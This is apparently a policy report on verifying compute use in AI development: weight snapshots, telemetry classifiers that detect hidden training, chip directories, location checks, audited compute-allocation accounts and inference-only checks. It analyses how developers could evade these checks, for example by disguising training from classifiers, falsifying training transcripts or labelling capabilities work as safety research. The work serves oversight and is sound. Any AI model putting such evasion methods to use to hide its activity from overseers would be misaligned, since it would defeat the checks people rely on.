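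An undeclared training run can go unnoticed even in a well-known data centre. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year. If the owner can account for 97% of them, the missing 3% comes to 26 million, slightly more than the worked example needs. Chips are idle or under repair more than 3% of the time, so inspectors could not treat a gap of that size as proof of an undeclared run. They would need measurements from the machines, or audited company accounts, to find out what the chips were doing.

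### Snapshots of the weights

The most detailed plan for getting such evidence is in Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model). The plan combines changes to the chips, records kept by the developer and a directory of who owns each chip.

During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit proposes changing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, so that it occasionally pauses the chip and copies those weights to the developer's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number in the copy. It would store the hash where the developer cannot alter it, or send it to a server the inspector trusts. The inspector could later ask for the copy and check it against the hash.

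The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the developer could load different weights just before each one. They can be rare, and Shavit assumes one every ten days on average because each pause may hold up all the other chips working on the same run.

For this to work, the chip must run only firmware that its maker has signed. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat that protection, but usually has to damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Inspectors would therefore examine randomly chosen chips. They would check each serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold the chip and substituted another, then read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Owners who don't want inspectors in the building could send the servers to a neutral site.

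Monitoring through firmware has a serious gap, because the same chips can also simulate the climate and Shavit found no simple way for the firmware to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to be allowed to exempt some of their chips. A company that exempted a fifth of its 100,000 chips would have 20,000 unmonitored, which is enough for the training run in the worked example.

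### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector can learn nothing from a snapshot alone, because it is just a long list of numbers. To show how the snapshot was produced, the developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved during training. Training is close to deterministic, so the right data and settings should produce the weights in the snapshot, and almost no other combination should.

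Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two will differ slightly because of small variations in the hardware, so the inspector allows a margin.

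Suppose the transcript of the worked example has 1,000 segments and the inspector re-runs ten. That takes 1% of the original computation, or 200 chips for 52 days. If the developer had invented half of the segments, the chance that all ten checks would miss the invented ones is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Ten checks would miss a single falsified segment 99% of the time. This would be a problem for a rule against particular training data, since a little forbidden data might fit into one segment. It matters much less for a rule on training compute, because a developer would have to falsify a large part of the record to make a run look much smaller than it was.

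Developers would not hand over their data and weights to the inspector for this check. Shavit proposes a small cluster that both the developer and the inspector trust, with no outside connection. The developer at first gives the inspector only hashes of the files, and later loads the files themselves into the cluster. The check runs there, and only the result leaves the cluster.

It is still unclear whether a determined developer could produce a false transcript that would pass the check. The re-running method comes from earlier work on proving who trained a model, and by 2023 other researchers had found ways to fool it. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot know what the snapshots will contain. He also wants every run to start from weights generated by a known procedure, so a developer cannot report one long run as several short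 ones. He leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

Committing to the data in advance is also hard for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist until the model has made those attempts. This was a minor exception in 2023, but developers now use far more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

### How many chips to inspect

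Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips to catch a large run. Suppose developers must report any run above 10^25 FLOP. A developer with 100,000 chips secretly uses 20,000 of them for the 52-day run in the worked example. It crosses the threshold after about 14 days, so any snapshot from the remaining 38 days would be evidence of a breach. At one snapshot every ten days on average:

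chance that a chip in the run holds such a snapshot = 1 − e^(−3.8) ≈ 98%

share of all the developer's chips that hold one = 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 19.5%

chance that n random inspections all miss = 0.805^n

With 11 inspections, the chance of missing the run is about 9%. The table shows how the number of inspections grows if inspectors must search a larger pool for the same 20,000 chips.

| Chips in the pool | Inspections for a 90% chance of success | For a 99% chance |
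|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 million | 117 | 234 |
| 20 million | about 2,350 | about 4,700 |

The last row covers roughly all the AI chips shipped by late 2025. It would apply if inspectors suspected nobody in particular, or if several companies might have pooled their chips.

A run that used fewer chips would be harder to find. Shavit therefore assumes that a developer might spread a run over a whole year, running every chip at peak speed. He estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

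These figures depend on every chip having the snapshot feature and on inspectors having a complete list of chips, and neither is true today. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. They have sold millions more since, so a government that adopted the scheme now would have to wait years for most of the old chips to wear out or become too slow to matter.

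### Recognising training from routine readings

Existing chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings, which could give inspectors some evidence without revealing the customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from these readings.

They took nine readings a second apart during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. They used this data to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees. It classified each 30 seconds of readings by whether the chip was training a model.

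The program was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else as training. It was also more than 99% accurate on a chip model that the researchers had left out of the data used to build it.

Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, retraining the program to recognise each round's disguises before looking for new ones. Disguises often worked against a program trained only on ordinary jobs, and some almost always did. Once the program had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every further case.

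A regulator would care most about disguises the program has never seen. The program caught an average of 95% of these when the person designing the disguise had no access to it. When the designer had studied its inner workings, it caught between 43% and 87%, depending on the method.

Rahman and Tajdari call that last case, in which a developer has stolen the program from the regulator, a disaster scenario. Such a theft seems more likely than they suggest. If every cloud provider had to run the same program, hundreds of people would have access to it, and some providers own shares in the developers they would be monitoring. A regulator should probably keep several versions of the program and change them often.

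Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. A developer can disguise this by spreading the energy use out or mixing the training with other work, but the run then takes longer or needs more chips.

The largest test used eight chips at once, and nobody knows how well the program would do on 20,000. It may do better, because chips that work together exchange data in recognisable patterns, and the program caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips. The results also assume the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable in a rented data centre, where the customer does not control the underlying machines. But a developer with its own data centre could send false readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant features that are not yet available.

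The program also cannot distinguish a declared run from an undeclared one, or a large run from a small one. Training is legal and common, so most of the chips found to be training would be doing lawful work. The program would be most useful at a site whose owner has declared it inference-only, because any training there would contradict the declaration. Elsewhere, inspectors would have to combine the program's results with cloud companies' customer records.

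### Following chips from factory to owner

The methods described so far apply to data centres that inspectors know about. To find the others, Shavit proposes tracking chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Governments could count the chips at each factory, for instance with video cameras on key machines, and record every later transfer in a directory of owners. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Random inspections would test the directory, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

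The directory would have to be extremely accurate. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of 20 million chips, 20,000 would still be missing, enough for the worked example. Some chips break or get lost, and owners do not always keep good records, so an inspector would need to know whether the missing chips came from thousands of owners or mostly from one.

Location checks could help. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

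300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 km. An owner cannot make a chip seem closer than it is, because the chip cannot reply before it receives the request, unless someone has stolen the secret key it uses to sign. But a slow connection makes a nearby chip seem far away. The method can therefore show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in or what it is doing. Thousands of chips failing to reply at once would also be a warning. The method would not work on most older chips, because they lack suitable firmware.

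No American law yet creates a directory of this kind. Export licences show the government who first bought a chip abroad, and the November 2026 rule on remote access requires some foreign data centres to investigate their customers, but neither tracks chips within the United States. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require makers to build location checks into advanced chips before exporting them. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report breaches of chip export controls. The Senate passed it this year, according to Rahman, but it will lapse in early January if the House has not passed it by then.

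Both bills are meant to keep chips out of China. A government that wanted to know about every large run would also need to track chips sold domestically, and Congress has shown much less interest in that.

### Finding the buildings

Inspectors can also use power records and satellite images to look for computing sites. These sites tend to draw a lot of power day and night, unlike a factory that closes at weekends. A regulator could ask power companies for a list of their largest customers, remove those with a known purpose, and visit the rest.

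This would work well in a country whose government wanted to find the sites. If the government were hiding them, the power company would keep quiet, and outsiders would depend on satellites and spies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Satellite analysts may miss a site as small as the one in the worked example, which is well below 100 megawatts. They also cannot find a cluster hidden inside a declared data centre, so an inspector would have to go in and count the machines.

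According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A, a plan for an international slowdown, estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that companies could declare. It also says that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. That may well be true of a race to build the most advanced model, but a secret project could fall far behind the leading developers and still produce a model above the European threshold. One per cent of the chips shipped by late 2025 is about 200,000, ten times as many as the worked example needs.

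### Training spread over many small sites

Developers prefer to keep their chips close together because the chips have to exchange so much data. Researchers have been reducing that amount, so it may become practical to train a large model at many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. Each site could be too small to spot in satellite images and too small for the law to require registration.

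Rahman built a computer model of such runs, based on published experiments, to test whether registration rules would cover them. The strictest rule he could find, and the one he tested, was a proposal from MIRI, where he works, to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. He concludes that a developer could keep each cluster below that limit and still pass 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, or 10^26 FLOP with about $3.8 billion.

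The resulting models would be worse than these totals suggest. Spreading the work out wastes computation, and small sites have too little memory for a model of the best size. By Rahman's own figures, the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model about as good as one from a normal run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 took more than twenty times that smaller amount, so the paper's conclusion that such models could be "as capable as current frontier models" is hard to accept. Thresholds are based on the number of operations, however, so the developer would still have broken the law.

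All of this is extrapolation. The largest real run of this type that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. He also allows the secret run to last up to two years, assuming that a treaty has slowed progress elsewhere, but finds that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds.

His main recommendation for registration is to count memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can hold a large model and stay under a limit based only on speed. He would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In his model, this raises the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half, and a developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations would stay exempt.

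That change would not stop such a run, but it would make it easier to detect by other means. More sites require more chips, so more would be unaccounted for in a chip directory. They also require more staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman rates chip directories with location checks and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups. He expects both to work less well against governments, especially whistleblower programmes. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, and he rejects limits on internet speed because they would harm ordinary users.

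Under current laws, developers don't need to spread a training run over small sites to avoid reporting a cluster. The 20,000 chips in the worked example could all have been in one building and still fallen below the cluster threshold that the United States proposed in 2024, and the EU's AI Act does not require developers to register clusters. Developers would have a reason to spread out their runs only if governments adopted far lower limits.

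### Proving that nothing happened

American, British and Soviet diplomats ran into the same difficulty in the talks on a nuclear test ban that began in Geneva in 1958. A large explosion was easy to detect from abroad, but the negotiators also wanted to be sure that nobody had tested anything in a year when no test was detected. Instruments picked up many small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and scientists could not always tell them from small underground explosions.

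The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of these tremors. The Soviet government suspected the visits would be a cover for spying. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

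Inspectors can rule out undeclared training only above a certain size, and only if they can settle doubtful cases. They could not honestly certify that a country had done no secret training, but they might be able to say that it almost certainly had no undeclared site above 100 megawatts, and explain how they had investigated each suspicious building. A treaty or law should set its threshold high enough for inspectors to make such a statement, because a ban on runs too small to detect would mainly restrain those willing to obey it.

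Negotiators should also agree in advance on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in a cluster's operation. Without agreed steps, governments would have to choose between ignoring a warning and accusing a rival of cheating.

Unlike inspectors looking for underground nuclear tests, AI inspectors would have no tremors to guide them to a suspicious site. But a data centre would still be there when they arrived, whereas a small tremor in a remote place may leave nothing to see.

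Joint experiments eventually helped the United States and the Soviet Union resolve a dispute over how to measure nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not come into force until 1990, partly because of that dispute. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. Engineers now want to do something similar for AI. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware company working on verification tools, cites the 1988 experiment as a model.

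Governments have since accepted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept in 1963. Under a treaty in force from 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

Leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for slowing AI development in a coordinated way. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted government-backed arrangements that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In August, Perrigo (2026) described the people who would have to build these tools as "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

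Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot uses network taps, which record the data passing between machines, and recomputes some of the work to see whether the results match. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that engineers can add taps to existing data centres, either inside them or on the lines to the outside. The taps can store fingerprints of the traffic to be checked later against what the owner declared. Taps could therefore be useful years before chip makers change their designs.

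Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This is valuable because the companies that build the tools also hope to sell them.

Confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's files, is further along. Recent Nvidia chips have this security feature, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used such technology in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model privately. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today on a limited scale for less sensitive work. But a leading model's weights are among the most sensitive commercial data, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential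 computing.

| Tool | Position in late 2026 | Main thing still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Available on recent chips | That it can resist attackers backed by a government |
| Network taps with recomputation | Pilot on one rack | That it works for a whole data centre |
| Recognising training from chip readings | Tests on up to eight chips | That the readings are genuine, and that it works on thousands of chips |
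| Re-running training segments | Research method | That a developer cannot pass with a false record |
| Snapshots of weights | Shavit's design | That chip makers will add them, and that governments can trust the makers |
| Location checks | Proposed for new chips | That enough chips can take part |
| Satellite images | In regular use | That analysts can find small sites |

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists other approaches that researchers are studying, including sensors that measure power use from outside the chip and zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, and they are attractive because nobody has to trust the hardware. In 2023, though, Shavit judged that cryptographic methods were far too slow for the largest runs.

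Cost estimates are still rough. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that the first equipment will cost less than $10 billion in total and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. Plan A calls on governments to adopt its proposals, and its estimates cover devices that nobody has yet made in large numbers. Shavit also points to running costs, including paused chips, stored checkpoints and repeated training. He thinks developers would accept an extra 1% on their computing bill far more readily than 20%.

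Methods that rely on people need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work among their six main ways of checking compliance. They believe governments could get some assurance from these fairly soon, whereas a determined cheat could probably evade the technical tools until engineers improve them substantially.

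A regulator enforcing a duty to report can start with existing tools, because a missed run would not give a rival country a decisive advantage. Governments that agreed to stop training altogether would need much more certainty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as an interested outsider, expects that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the owners switch them back on for permitted work. Even if this added 20% to the computing bill, it would seem cheap to a company compared with leaving tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

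## Audited accounts of how companies use their computing power

A company can do a great deal to advance AI without a large training run, by testing new methods in small experiments and using its models to write and filter training data. A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each add up to 10^26 FLOP, but each is a hundredth of the size at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Some researchers therefore want developers to account for all their computing, much as they already account for their money, and to let outsiders audit those accounts.

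### Why count more than training runs

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wrote Plan A, proposed audited accounts of computing use in November 2026 as "verified compute allocation disclosures". In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that delaying training runs achieves little if research continues during the delay. The company would accumulate new methods, creating what he calls a "software overhang", and use them all when the run went ahead, or a thief might take them first.

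In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's own forecasting model to estimate that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, without stopping research, would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. Even if the true delay were five times as long, it would be about a third of the six weeks.

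Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how quickly a company's methods improve:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Researchers, whether human or AI, come up with ideas and use computing power to test them. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling research computing without adding labour speeds up progress by about 37%. The model's exponents are another analyst's assumption, but Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after accounting for the extra computing that Anthropic would have had reason to give its more productive researchers.

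Training thresholds also leave out inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model might need only 10^24 FLOP of training, instead of 10^26, to gain the same ability if it samples many answers or reasons at length. An account of all the computing a company does would include inference.

### From a job log to a published account

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe accounts in which a company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or customer responsible. In one invented entry, a training script used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s. The entry for a research job would also identify the code, the data, the agent that started the job and any jobs it started in turn, so an auditor could follow a chain of automated experiments.

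For inference, the log would record the model, the amount of text and whether the output later went into training. It would include transcripts except where the company has promised a customer not to keep them, so auditors would know less about those customers' work.

The company would then convert its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company does its research on 100,000 old chips and serves customers with 100,000 new ones. If a new chip counts as 2.5 old ones, research takes 29% of the computing power. If it counts as five, because the company measures speed in a number format that suits the new chips, research takes 17%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion rates, but a common set of rates would be safer.

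Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they make the company's models more capable. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives two example allocations, one for a company without limits and one for a company that has moved computing power away from research.

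| Category | What it includes | Without limits | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answers to outside users and businesses | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | Answers the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing them | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | Training, experiments, data preparation and internal AI work that improve models | 64% | 19% |
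| Non-capabilities R&D | Research that does little to improve capabilities, such as some safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities totals are 66% and 20%. Inference for the company's own use, including tests, coding agents and a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning, may or may not count as capabilities work, depending on its purpose. The first column probably gives research a larger share than some real companies do, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025.

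The company would publish its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, selected at random with probability proportional to the computing they used.

That sample could be surprisingly effective. Take a company with a million H100-equivalents, which has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. The 20,000 chips in the worked example would use 6.7 million of them, or 2%. If the company labelled that run as safety research in the second allocation, it would make up about 18% of the non-capabilities category:

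chance that 30 random picks all miss it = 0.82^30 ≈ 0.3%

But the company writes the descriptions, so the auditor would still have to look at the code to see that the label was false.

Lifland writes that auditors have to check that the computing they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no computing they cannot see. The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Auditors would need a lot of access, though. According to Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive wants a law requiring leading companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. People with that access could do much of the audit.

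### What a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives. In their summary of the estimate, they do not specify what the 6% is a share of. The accounts divide up all of a company's computing, so it probably means six percentage points of the total. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities could then be using 26%.

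For a company with a million H100-equivalents, six points over two weeks comes to:

1,000,000 × 336 hours × 0.06 ≈ 20 million chip-hours

20 million × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is four-fifths of the amount in the worked example, in a single reporting period. If the 6% is a share of the reported capabilities figure, a company that reports 20% could hide only 1.2% of its computing. The table shows how long the hidden chips would take to complete runs of different sizes in each case.

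| | 6% of all computing | 6% of a reported 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 5 days | 24 days |
| Time to complete the worked example | 17 days | 87 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 48 days | 241 days |

So under either reading, the published percentages could not rule out an undeclared run above the European threshold at a company of this size. A bigger company could hide more computing power within the same percentage. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is about 104,000.

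The same error matters less when measuring the pace of research. A company that reported using 20% of its computing power for research but actually used 26% would have 30% more research computing than it reported. By Tadepalli's formula, its methods would improve about an eighth faster than at 20%, or up to 30% faster if the extra chips increased its AI labour in the same proportion. That is a real advantage, but its methods would still improve much more slowly than if it used 66%.

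The job log would be more useful than the percentages for finding a single run. An auditor could add up the jobs that contributed to one model and compare the total with the figure the developer reported to the European Commission. To underreport a run, a developer would then have to keep jobs out of the log or disguise the links between them.

### Mislabelled, secret and outsourced work

Nobody has found a precise way to separate research that makes models more capable from research that does not. A tool for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning might make the model safer, but the company could also use it to produce better training data. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, but they would include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety work. However,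 if capabilities research were limited, some valuable safety research would have to compete with ordinary model development for the same allowance of computing power.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a way around the problem. A company would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish all the code and results from the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company has little to gain from disguising an advance as safety research if its rivals can read about it. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work. But some safety research describes how to defeat safeguards and should stay private, so a company could try to hide capabilities work under the exceptions. The 70% and 25% minimums would also leave at most 5% for everything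 else.

Companies will object that the accounts reveal trade secrets. Rivals could infer from a sudden rise in research computing that a new model was coming, and a fall in customer use could alarm investors. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, so a company could give the full account to an auditor or regulator alone. The auditor might then announce only that the company had stayed below a certain share. That would be enough for rivals who were slowing down on condition that others did the same, although the public would learn less.

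Executives could also lie, or employees could mislead them. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the accounts first in the safety frameworks that large developers already publish under California's SB 53, then in documents that carry more serious liability, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies more carefully if they could be held liable for a false account. This seems plausible for financial reports but less so for SB 53, whose penalties are small for companies of this size. A legal duty would also let employees who knew of a false account rely on California's older whistleblower law.

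Computing bought elsewhere is harder to audit. A company could rent chips under another name, use a rival's model for its research, or let a friendly start-up do the experiments and later buy the results. Dean and Larsen propose that companies state explicitly that they are not doing this. Auditors could compare the statement with bank records and cloud bills. But at the EU study's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the worked example would cost roughly $25 million, which might not stand out at a company that spends billions on computing. If the start-up paid for its own chips, there might be no payment to find until much later.

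### Checking only for inference

Another group of researchers would prove that a data centre is used only to run permitted models, which would avoid the need to classify research. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this inference-only verification and contrasts it with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits. The hardware company Amodo wants to make inference-only use provable, among other claims.

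A rule that allows no training at all is simple because inspectors do not have to decide what a training job is for. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a developer could not save a half-trained model. It also suggests recomputing outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the data leaving the machines could carry a hidden message. It argues that either measure would probably make training with current methods infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That exception is important because companies are trying to automate this kind of research.

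Other evidence could come from the chips or from cryptography. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that the current a chip draws can reveal training hidden among declared inference, unless the operator corrupts the reference recording. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system that proves mathematically which model produced an answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times. At that rate, a company that proved one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to its inference computing. Inspectors would also have to account for chips that produced no answers, since those could be in use for training.

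On 1 December, Lui warned against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only checks. She agrees that these checks could support a verifiable global pause in training. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Governments that had prepared only for a complete halt would have no good way to check a partial one.

Inference can also advance research. AI agents can invent and write up new training methods using only inference, and a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning are inference too. A data centre could therefore pass every inference-only check and still add to the software overhang. An account that recorded the purpose of each job would at least show how much computing power went into such work.

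The accounts depend on a company letting auditors read its logs. A government could require this at home, but few would allow a rival's inspectors the same access. Inference-only checks suit a treaty better because inspectors could rely more on measurements and less on company records, but they are not ready for that use either. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. The basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use, but he found none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself.

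### Should the accounts come with a limit?

Larsen and Dean also propose capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on capabilities research. Unlike publishing accounts, a cap would slow research down. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. By Tadepalli's formula, cutting the share spent on capabilities research from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labour stayed the same. The real effect would probably be larger, because AIs doing research run on the same chips. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare a more lasting agreement.

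They want disclosure and limits to go together because a limit is easy to evade if nobody knows how all the chips are being used. Companies that set up the accounts voluntarily would also give legislators a tested system to build on. A company that chose to slow down could prove it, which might encourage others to follow.

But a limit would also make the accounts less reliable, because a company could run more capabilities experiments by labelling some of them safety research. It gains little from doing this when there is no limit. Tying the accounts to a limit could also lose them the support of people who favour openness but oppose a slowdown.

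Some of that opposition concerns China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies cut research from 66% of their computing to 15% and Chinese companies stayed at 66%, the United States would still have about twice China's research computing. But if five American companies divided the American total evenly and China pooled its chips, each American company would have less than half of China's research computing.

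Auditors could also use the same accounts to check that a company gives a minimum share of its computing to safety research, or that it stays under a cap on capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) supports the minimum share over the cap. In its economic model, a regulator limits both the loss of services to customers and the delay to new capabilities. Moving computing from customers to early safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% on pessimistic assumptions, and from 25% to 14% on optimistic ones. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. This result depends on the model's limits on delay, and a regulator willing to accept a much longer delay might gain more from a cap.

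Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Two members of the AI Futures Project, writing under the forum names elifland and romeo, compare waiting periods with caps on computing power for AI research in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, and a combination as best. A waiting period requires much the same accounts as a cap, because auditors have to know which model each internal job uses.

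California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. From April 2027, it would impose a research cap and a waiting period, neither yet specified, on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers would also have to publish their compute allocations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but list serious weaknesses. Companies could do their research with models below 10^25 FLOP, which are exempt, or outsource it to smaller firms. Each developer could also choose how to measure its computing, which would let it exploit the difference between old and new chips.

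The bill would not require independent verification of the allocations until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. During those 18 months, companies would have a strong reason to understate their research, and nobody outside could check. It would be better to start the audits at least a few months before the cap, while companies still had little to gain from mislabelling their work. Auditors would then know each company's normal allocation and could question a sudden reported shift to safety research when the cap took effect.

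## Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

Many ideas for overseeing training runs come from other fields. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, calls checks on customers for computing power "a natural extension" of the checks that banks make on theirs. Whether a borrowed scheme works depends on who the authority is looking for, what harm it fears, how many cases it can safely miss and what it can do with a report.

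The table compares seven schemes by the choices any reporting scheme involves. The gene synthesis row describes the American policy of November 2026, which, NTI notes, a future administration could revise. The cloud provider row follows *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a proposal for checking how much computing power restricted customers receive.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who reports | Contents | When | Recipient | How someone checks it | What can follow |
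|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice of runs, proposed in 2024 | A run above 10^26 operations | Developer | Plans, security, test results | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Commerce Department | Questions, list of large clusters | More questions |
| EU notice of runs | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Compute estimate | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | Requests for information, evaluations | Safety duties, fines, recall |
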